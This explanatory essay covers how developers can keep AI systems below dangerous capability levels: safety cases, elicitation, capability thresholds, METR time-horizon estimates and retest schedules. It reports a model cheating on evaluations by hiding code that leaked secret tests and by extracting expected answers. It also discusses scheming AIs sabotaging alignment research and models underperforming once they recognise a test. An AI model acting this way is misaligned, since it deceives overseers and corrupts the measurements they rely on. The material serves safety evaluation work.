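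Bob calls the machine useless. Alice replies that it could advance mathematics further than people could in 200 years, perhaps by determining whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob says that it would advance some areas of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's work by a week or a month, because MIRI's researchers mostly have to work out which theorems are worth proving. Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, but Bob objects that it could then influence the design of later AIs.

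But Alice's oracle is both useful and safe for a mathematician who wants to know whether one particular theorem is true. Bob calls it useless only because he wants it to save the world.

Even for that purpose, he may be too dismissive. Programmers can express some security requirements as theorems, such as "no message from outside can make this program overwrite its own code". Proofs of this kind could make hospitals and power grids harder to attack, which would raise the danger line for other AIs. Programmers would still have to write programs that meet these requirements, and even a perfect program wouldn't stop an attacker who persuades an employee to reveal a password.

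Early in the dialogue, Bob compares the oracle with a "genie", an AI that carries out instructions in the world. An oracle that is only slightly safer wouldn't be worth the loss of power, he argues. Suppose that a genie has a 10% chance of being safe and, if safe, a 90% chance of ending the danger from other AIs. An oracle has a 50% chance of being safe but then only a 5% chance of ending the danger. If an unsafe AI of either kind is fatal, the chances of success are

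- 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% for the genie,
- 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% for the oracle.

On these numbers Bob should choose the genie, even though it is much more likely to kill everyone. But a safe oracle that fails to end the danger leaves people alive to try something else. If their later attempts have a 20% chance of success, the oracle's total chance of success becomes 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 12%, and Bob should choose the oracle. Yudkowsky gives those later attempts little weight because he expects somebody else to build a dangerous AI soon. People who expect to have more time, or to use it better, can reasonably prefer the weaker system.

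### Safety research as the job

Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AIs pursue the goals their makers intend), replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that AIs could permanently disempower humanity, and that strong technical barriers probably won't slow their progress around human level. But he thinks the search for a single pivotal act is misguided.

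Christiano says AIs could reduce the danger in several smaller ways. They could speed up alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, or use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. These opportunities presumably include badly protected computers and easy ways of making money. Each of the three tasks should require less ability than destroying all the world's GPUs.

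Christiano expects AIs to help with research in small ways, by suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before they can double the pace of AI development. By the time they can double it, he thinks they will also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. He also doesn't expect AIs to lie in wait without showing their abilities, because training constantly favours the ones that do impressive things. An AI that could design molecular machines would therefore have had slightly less impressive predecessors, and people would have seen what those could do.

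Yudkowsky says that when people propose using AI only for some safe-looking task, the task usually either needs powerful thinking that isn't safe or wouldn't stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Christiano disagrees, but says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, so on this point we have two conflicting forecasts and little proof of either.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives more of the reasoning on Christiano's side. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can't do catastrophic harm, even with what their own research makes possible, but do a lot of good safety work. His target is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI might be able to help people align a superintelligence even if people couldn't do it alone.

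Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research at that level. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, for instance to keep control of its successors. So somebody will probably have an AI that can do the research for at least some time before anyone loses control.

This argument has two gaps. Even if every AI that can take over can also do the research, the two abilities could arrive together, which would leave no safe range between them. That premise may also be wrong, because an AI might take over by hacking, persuasion and running thousands of copies of itself while remaining a mediocre researcher. Many people have seized power without being able to do science. The AI might need alignment research later to keep control, but that wouldn't help the people it had already displaced.

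Carlsmith is also concerned with loss of control, which is only one of the catastrophes a developer might worry about. An AI could be in his sweet spot and still be more than capable enough to help criminals attack a power grid. This risk matters less for an AI that does research inside one company, because the company can restrict its use to a few employees.

Doing alignment research may itself bring an AI closer to a dangerous level of ability. Carlsmith acknowledges that the research makes an AI think about subjects such as human psychology, game theory and computer security. Removing those subjects from the training data would make the AI safer but worse at the research. Carlsmith accepts the extra risk, partly because leading models have already been trained on ordinary text that covers these subjects.

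How long the range lasts matters as much as whether it exists. Suppose that good alignment research takes an AI that can complete a month of human work, or 160 hours, and that a takeover takes one that can complete a year of it, or 2,000 hours. If the length of task that AIs can complete doubles every four months, they cross the range in

4 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 160) ≈ 15 months.

If AIs speed up AI development and the doubling time falls to two months, they cross the gap between the useful and dangerous levels in seven months. If the doubling time stays at four months but better security raises the dangerous level to 20,000 hours, they take 28 months. Nobody knows where either level is. In principle, a developer could cap ability by stopping partway and using the same AI for years.

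It may be difficult to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. One contribution to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, unless somebody interrupts the jump. Any plan that uses such an AI to build defences depends on stopping before that jump.

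Keeping an AI too weak to be dangerous also means going without the benefits a stronger AI could safely provide. In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith roughly estimates this loss. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a yearly risk of 0.1% that something other than AI destroys humanity or its future. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, waiting a year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to people alive now and to future generations. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

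### Whether people can trust the research

An AI in the safe range is useful only if people can tell good research from bad. Christiano is confident that they can, because he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Carlsmith is more worried, and distinguishes research that people can test by experiment or formal proof from research that they can judge only by thinking about it.

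If an AI claims to have built a monitor that catches more cheating, researchers can test the claim by planting some cheating and seeing how much the monitor finds. They have no such test for a claim that a certain kind of mind will stay honest after becoming far more intelligent than people. Human researchers already disagree about which alignment research is good. When they judge a colleague's work, they can at least consider whether the colleague seems to be trying to get it right, which is harder to know about an AI.

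Carlsmith would therefore automate the testable research first. AIs could do a huge amount of it, including work on better ways to judge other AIs, and people could use the results to help automate the rest. This seems sensible, but the testable part has to be large enough to give people what they need for the rest.

The problem is worse if the AI is a schemer. It could deliberately do poor work, or produce research with hidden flaws. Suppose it produces 200 results, sabotages 10 of them, and reviewers catch 90% of the sabotaged ones. One still gets through, and the developer might rely on it when building the next AI.

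Some people believe that any AI that can do serious science at the level of top human experts would be a schemer by default. But Carlsmith finds it plausible that early AIs that do research won't be schemers, especially if they resemble current models, which he thinks are quite unlikely to be scheming. An individual AI also may not need long-term goals, even if its field has them. It could carry out short research tasks under a method such as MONA, while people or other AIs decide how the tasks fit together.

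He also considers getting research from AIs that may be scheming. The developer would have to check the work very thoroughly, get the AIs to do their best, and block every other route to catastrophe. He calls this very dangerous and says that developers heading towards it should first look for another plan. Even then, he would treat it as a temporary way of learning how to rule out scheming.

A cap would help most here, because an AI that couldn't take over if it tried doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect. People only need to be able to check its work. But the cap also has to protect against everything the AI's research makes possible. If the AI discovers a much better way to train AIs and somebody uses it, the old cap no longer protects anyone.

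Carlsmith thinks we have "a real shot" at automating this research safely. He also lists more ordinary ways to fail, such as having too few examples of good work or too little time, and says he has no clever answer to them.

### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio, whose proposed Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals of its own, strongly objects to using untrusted AIs to design the next generation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he called this the "most crazy, dangerous bet" the industry is on track to make. He said that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so one that appears honest may be pretending.

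Bengio's alternative doesn't depend on keeping the AI weak. Developers would train it to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, instead of predicting what a person would write next. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so a model that imitates people may repeat the claim. A model trained as Bengio wants should give the claim a low probability while still accounting for the fact that people make it. Like a weather model, it would have no preference about the answer.

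If this works, the level of ability at which an AI takeover becomes a danger might be very high or might not exist, because ability alone doesn't give a system goals. The difficulty is then making the system useful, since, as Wiblin points out, people want agents and a pure predictor isn't one.

Bengio wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for agents that developers don't fully trust. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of various kinds of harm, and other software would block the action if any probability was too high. The predictor itself wouldn't have to act in the world.

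The threshold would have to be very low. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the software allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. Even if every estimate is right, the agent could cause nearly one serious harm a day on average within the rule. To keep the expected number of harms below one per century, the threshold would have to be about 1 in 365 million. Most actions would fall far below the limit, but a hostile agent might look for ones close to it. The predictor must also model the agent's plans well enough to predict the harm, so the ability it needs to be useful rises with the ability of the agents it guards.

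More recently, Bengio has worked on turning the predictor into an agent. The software could estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use those estimates to choose one. Despite his earlier warning about predictors turning into agents, he now believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to an agent if developers modify the training.

At the time of the interview, Bengio hadn't yet published the mathematics. Some critics doubt that the approach would be so reliable in practice, and others expect it to arrive too late. LawZero, the organisation he founded to develop the approach, had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so people should try several approaches.

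His guarantees would cover harm that the AI caused on its own, but not harm that people used it to cause. A criminal could describe a thousand ways of making a poison, ask how likely each is to work, and try the one with the highest probability. A better predictor would make this easier. Like any other AI, then, it would be dangerous to misuse above some level of ability, and its developers would still have to limit either what it knows or who can ask it questions.

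## Measuring whether a system is below the danger line

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that developers regularly test an AI's abilities while building it and treat certain results as an alarm. He calls this an ability tripwire. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' summary, the developers would shut the AI down if the tests revealed a new ability, unusually fast improvement at some skill, or performance close to a set threshold.

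Taken literally, the rules about new abilities and fast improvement would have stopped every leading developer years ago. Developers have adopted something closer to the rule about thresholds, so they have to find out how close the AI is to a threshold. Bostrom also foresaw that an advanced AI might get around a tripwire in an unexpected way, and that developers might lose patience with a tripwire that kept interrupting their work.

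### Arguing that an AI is too weak to be dangerous

Two 2024 papers, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues), describe how test results could support a claim of safety. Both use the idea of a safety case, which comes from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable.

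The simplest safety argument for an AI is an inability argument, which claims that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. Clymer and colleagues require this to hold even if the AI runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, or if the developer publishes its weights. A control argument claims only that the AI can't cause a catastrophe while its safeguards are working. Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data could support an inability argument. Passing risky requests to a weaker model supports only a control argument, because the stronger model keeps its abilities.

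Goemans and colleagues work through an example in which someone without technical training uses an AI to attack critical national infrastructure. The attack takes at least two abilities, finding a security flaw and exploiting it. For each ability, the developer chooses a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the contestant has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Software can mark these automatically by checking whether the contestant found the string.

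The developer also needs a pass mark, which should come from tests on people. In an invented example, untrained volunteers solve 5 of 50 challenges with only a search engine, while apprentices in computer security solve 20. If the volunteers solve 12 with the AI's help, they have improved but are still not as good as the apprentices, and the developer can argue that the AI is too weak for this attack. But real criminals may try harder than volunteers and so get more out of the AI.

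Testing directly whether an AI can make a biological weapon would be dangerous, so researchers use substitutes called proxy tasks. Clymer and colleagues suggest asking the AI questions about the subject, with 50% as a possible pass mark. To test whether an AI could earn money and copy itself across the internet, they give the example of having it set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

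An AI's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the catastrophe requires the ability that the task tests. An AI that can't find flaws in a login system might still trick somebody into letting it in. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the easiest routes to harm, since an AI that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones. They also warn that the people choosing the tests may favour ones that the AI fails, because failure allows it to be released, so they want outsiders to check the choice. Developers can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so they have to watch how people use the AI after release and be ready to take it offline.

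Researchers didn't expect inability arguments to last. Clymer and colleagues thought that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly forecasts that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that later ones would have to show that nobody could use a dangerous ability to cause unacceptable harm.

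### The thresholds developers use

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means contributing to the development of better AIs. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

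- find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help;
- devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

This definition describes an ability but not the catastrophe it could lead to. It also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so whoever applies it has to use judgement.

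Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A model below one of its developer's thresholds can therefore still be useful to attackers. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches them.

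### Getting the model to do its best

An AI may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers haven't found how to bring it out. Elicitation is meant to rule out the second explanation. The testers try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, improve the harness, and fine-tune the model, training it a little further on similar tasks. Goemans and colleagues want them to repeat this on practice problems until the model makes no more avoidable mistakes and further work brings little improvement.

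How hard the testers have to try depends on the attacker they have in mind. A novice will probably type in a request and accept the answer. A government may have a private collection of security flaws to train the model on, and the testers can't match that.

Clymer and colleagues put most weight on fine-tuning the model with examples of people doing the task. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, though not proof. There may have been too few examples, or the model may be able to succeed by a method the examples didn't include. Models also sometimes recognise a test, and may then perform below their ability.

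The harness alone can greatly change a result. ARC-AGI-3 tests a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments, where it has to work out the rules by trying things. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

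With the standard harness, the model could keep notes it chose. The adapter also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. So the same model did far better when more of its state survived between requests, although the compression may account for some of the difference. Extra reasoning effort can't explain the improvement, because EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) lists the lower score at maximum effort and the higher one at the lower "high" setting.

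The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with a rival's model, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because an attacker will use whatever software gets the most out of the model. If the danger line on this test were 70%, testers with only the standard harness would have declared Astra safe. An operator who plans to reset the model after every request could reasonably test it with those resets, but the result would support only a control argument, because anyone who stole the weights could run them without the resets.

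### What ten failures prove

Testers also have to repeat each test, because a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If its chance of success is *p* each time, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that ten straight failures leave open, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 0.26. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

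| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a network range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The first model to complete the range did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, it had about a 3% chance of failing all ten, and the testers would then have reported that no model could complete the range. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. The successful result is also imprecise, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%.

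More attempts narrow the range, but they cost money, and each may take many hours on a long task. The calculation also accounts only for chance. It assumes the attacker will use the model exactly as the testers did, and a better harness could change *p* substantially.

Testers can learn more from the same ten attempts if they record how far the model got. Ten failures at the last step of an attack are much more worrying than ten failures at the first. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend testing models on parts of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it. If a model can manage only the easier versions, its margin of safety is the difference in difficulty between those and the real task. They give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They say it is hard to rule out that a better harness will make more capable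 models dangerous, so the margin has to be large.

### How large the margin has to be

METR's time horizon is convenient for measuring a safety margin because it is a length of time rather than a pass or a fail. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive out of human control. This was an inability argument in practice, and it didn't need a precise estimate because even 350 minutes is far shorter than the months a research project can take.

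The method gave a much less useful estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

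| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Which figure is best probably depends on the catastrophe in question. An AI that steals the answer to a research problem hasn't shown that it can do research, so counting the theft as a success would exaggerate its ability to speed up AI development. But if the danger is that the AI will break out of its restrictions, finding a hole in the test software is close to the ability that matters.

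Even under METR's usual rule, the margin has to be wide. The top of the interval is 40 hours, which is

log₂(40 ÷ 11.3) ≈ 1.8

doublings above the estimate. If time horizons double every four months, which is roughly their recent pace, that is about seven months of progress. To be reasonably confident that Sol was below some danger line, a developer would have to treat it as though it were the model expected seven months later. With a line at 30 hours, for example, the estimate would be well below the line but the interval would include it. Leaving out the cheating makes things much worse. The top of that interval is more than seven doublings above its estimate, or about 29 months of progress.

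For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of the range was only 1.1 doublings above the estimate. One reason the uncertainty is growing is that fewer of the test tasks are still difficult for new models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes METR's set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Once a model completes most of the longest ones, the estimate depends on its results for the few that remain. Sol cheated on several of those, so leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removed the most useful data.

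This problem was known before Sol. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. METR described the difficulty in the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

METR still concluded that Sol was not Critical for self-improvement and couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. The conclusion seems reasonable, but trends are a poor guide to sudden jumps, when a danger test matters most. Some of the evidence also came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

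### Judging AI by real work

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that researchers choose tasks with a clear right answer because software can mark them, while real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he contrasts METR's results with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.

OpenAI's figures support him to some extent. *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. That suggests a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours in OpenAI's own research, compared with METR's 11.3 hours for Sol a few months earlier. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI estimated the human working times and its staff chose what to give the agents.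 Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

A developer can't conclude from this that the danger line is further away than it appears from the tests. Breaking into a bank is messy work too, but a criminal can use an AI for the parts it does well and do the rest by hand. An average over all kinds of work would hide an ability that is dangerous by itself.

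For self-improvement, researchers can skip proxy tasks and measure whether AI development is speeding up. METR did so in an eleven-week study of Anthropic, using interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, the models' abilities had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. AI may have caused 80% of the acceleration, although METR called that figure uncertain. The researchers also said that AI could not yet contribute substantially to the most important stages of training on its own.

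One of Anthropic's thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. But METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the question, because its interval ran from about 1.3 times the earlier speed, which would hardly be dramatic, to 3 times, which surely would be. This kind of measurement also detects an acceleration only after it has begun, so it can't serve as an early warning.

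### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its later models stayed at that level until early August, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the unreleased Astra, based on new test results and expert opinions. Before it knew whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and restricted its access to networks and tools.

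An inability argument requires developers to act whenever they can't rule out danger, so they have to treat an inconclusive test as a warning. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which lets developers delay action after an inconclusive test because danger hasn't been proven.

OpenAI settled the question on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing ways to exploit known flaws. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. While attempting this test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

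The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts directed Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a web page was enough to let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. These results nearly meet the threshold as worded, although two targets may not count as "many". They show what Astra could do with special access, since the ordinary version refuses much of this work.

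OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November and rated both Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, on a test that appears to be the new version of ExploitBench. This test could still show improvement because the older model had only partly mastered it, whereas scores on the original ExploitBench had already reached 100%. In tests by the security firm Irregular, no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

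Evaluators sometimes disagreed about how much the new model had improved. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. A developer who had commissioned only one of these evaluations would have had a clearer but less trustworthy picture.

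GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released after rating it High for self-improvement; Sol fell short of that rating. The tests included finding out why research experiments had failed, writing faster programs for OpenAI's chips, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. These tasks are all much smaller than building a leading model. Mowshowitz thought there were too few tests to give a good picture by themselves, but that they were sufficient when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

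None of these verdicts ended a project, whereas Bostrom's tripwire would have. When a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds, the company adds safeguards and then releases the model. In effect, the company has to replace its inability argument with a control argument.

### What a wrong verdict costs

If a developer wrongly declares a model safe, it may release the model without the safeguards that would have prevented a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights, because anyone may have copied them. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model, but has a strong commercial reason not to.

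Wrongly declaring a model dangerous also does harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Infobae adds that the restrictions on GPT-6.2 made it less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work. If such a model is below the danger line, people who defend computer systems needlessly lose a good tool, and flaws they could have fixed remain. Frequent false alarms would also wear out developers' patience with the tests, as Bostrom feared.

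Let *p* be the probability that a model is above the danger line, *D* the expected harm from wrongly calling it safe, and *F* the harm from wrongly calling it dangerous. The developer should restrict the model if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If *D* is 1,000 times as large as *F*, restricting the model is the better choice whenever *p* is more than about 0.1%. The ratio could be far higher for a catastrophe. Few tests can bring *p* that low unless the model is far below the danger line, so it is sensible to start taking precautions when tests "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed it.

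But the company that applies the rule may weigh *F* and *D* differently, because it bears much of *F* itself, in lost sales and delays, while most of *D* falls on other people. Outside testers can correct for this only if they are free to publish what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

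## Keeping a capped system at its level

A model that is safely below the dangerous level of ability in January can be above it by June, even if nobody has changed its weights. The January tests measured the model with a particular harness, particular instructions and a limited amount of computing time per answer. After a model's release, people keep improving the harness and instructions and giving it more computing time, and some can also train it further.

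### How a finished model gets better

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such improvements with the usual way of making a better model, using more computing power in training. If a model trained with an amount *C* is then improved until it scores as well as a plain model trained with a larger amount *C*′, the "compute-equivalent gain" of the improvement is *C*′ ÷ *C*.

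One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power, so on those tests, learning to use the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of each answer |
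|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
| Teaching it to use a web browser | Over 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on one maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |

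Most of the methods had a gain above 5. If developers used four times as much computing power each year, a gain of 5 would equal about 14 months of that growth. A cap with a year's margin could therefore fail after one change to the software.

The changes are also cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Teaching such a model to use a browser would cost about 0.01% of that in computing power, or $5,000, though the labour would cost more.

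These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. Inventors of a method tend to test it on tasks where it does well, and some methods help only with certain tasks, as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. One estimate for a maths test came out above a million, which reflects the formula more than the model's ability. The researchers also suspect that using several methods together gains much less than the product of their separate gains.

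The models in that study are now very old, but newer ones still improve in this way. In the 2026 experiments on rebuilding conversations, new software around an unchanged model greatly raised its scores. The same happened when GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. Neither result includes an estimate of the compute-equivalent gain, so we can't tell whether the typical gain has grown or shrunk since 2023.

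More computing time can make up for a weaker model when wrong answers are easy to recognise. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, wrote many candidate programs and discarded those that failed the example tests. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, though the larger version took about 100 times as much computing power to train. As computing gets cheaper, attackers can make more attempts even if nobody invents a new method.

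Copies of a model can also divide a job between them. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *N* copies finish it

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

times as fast as one copy. With *s* at 10%, a hundred copies are about nine times as fast, and no number of copies can be more than ten times as fast. A plan that would take one copy three months, long enough for somebody to notice, might take a hundred copies ten days. Tests on a single copy would miss this.

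### When to test again

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best improvements available and treating the result as a lower bound on what it may do later. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that precautions begin below the level that causes concern. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. The 10% bar is less cautious than it may look, because an attacker with ten independent attempts at such a task would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

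The size of the buffer determines how soon the developer must test again. Let *u* be the highest ability that the last test left plausible and *L* the danger line, both measured as time horizons. Let *d* be the time in which better tools and methods double what the same weights can do, and *r* the time the developer needs to run the next test and restrict the model. The longest safe interval is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*L* ÷ *u*) − *r*.

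With a danger line at 40 hours, a doubling time of eight months and two months to respond, the results are:

- 14 months if *u* is 10 hours;
- just over one month if *u* is 30 hours;
- less than zero if *u* is 35 hours, so the developer should restrict the model immediately.

All these inputs are invented, and *d* is especially uncertain. METR's doubling time of about four months is for successive new models, so it reflects better training as well as better tools. A developer with no estimate for its own model could use four months as a cautious value of *d*, which would shorten the first interval from 14 months to six.

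A schedule isn't enough, because a single new harness can bring a year's worth of improvement in a day. Developers should also test again when:

- somebody publishes a harness or tool that beats the one used in the last test;
- the developer adds a memory feature, raises the effort limit or cuts the price sharply;
- customers gain the ability to train the model further, or somebody steals the weights;
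- a user gets the model to do something that it failed to do in testing;
- the defences get worse, which lowers the danger line.

The fourth of these requires the developer to watch how people use the model. Davidson and colleagues think that good monitoring could reduce the need for a large buffer, because the developer could block a dangerous use when it appeared. This works only while the model runs on the developer's computers. If the weights are public, the buffer has to cover every improvement anyone will make for as long as copies survive.

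### What a lone freeze achieves

A developer can keep its own model below the danger line, but other developers may still cross it. The developers close behind it include makers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

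If these gaps persist, they roughly limit how long a freeze that others don't join can keep an ability from becoming widely available. Some of that time may already have passed when the freeze begins.

| When the developer freezes its leading model | Time left if open models are 4 months behind | Time left if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the model gains the ability | 4 months | 7 months |
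| 3 months later | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months later | None | 1 month |

The true time could be longer, since makers of open models can't train on the answers of a model that nobody outside its company has used. It could also be shorter, if another company releases an equally capable model. That company might add safeguards, whereas people can strip the safeguards from an open model.

Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead", because a developer can slow down without falling behind only while it is ahead. The extra months have some value, especially for computer security, where trusted defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar one. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines installed the repair each month, about 6% would still be vulnerable after four months and less than 1% after seven. For a biological threat, a few months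 might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

Finding or even fixing a flaw doesn't ensure that users get the repair. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a serious flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They didn't issue a new version at the time, so the repair went unused for about eight months, which is longer than the whole delay in the table.

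### Pauses and delays in 2026

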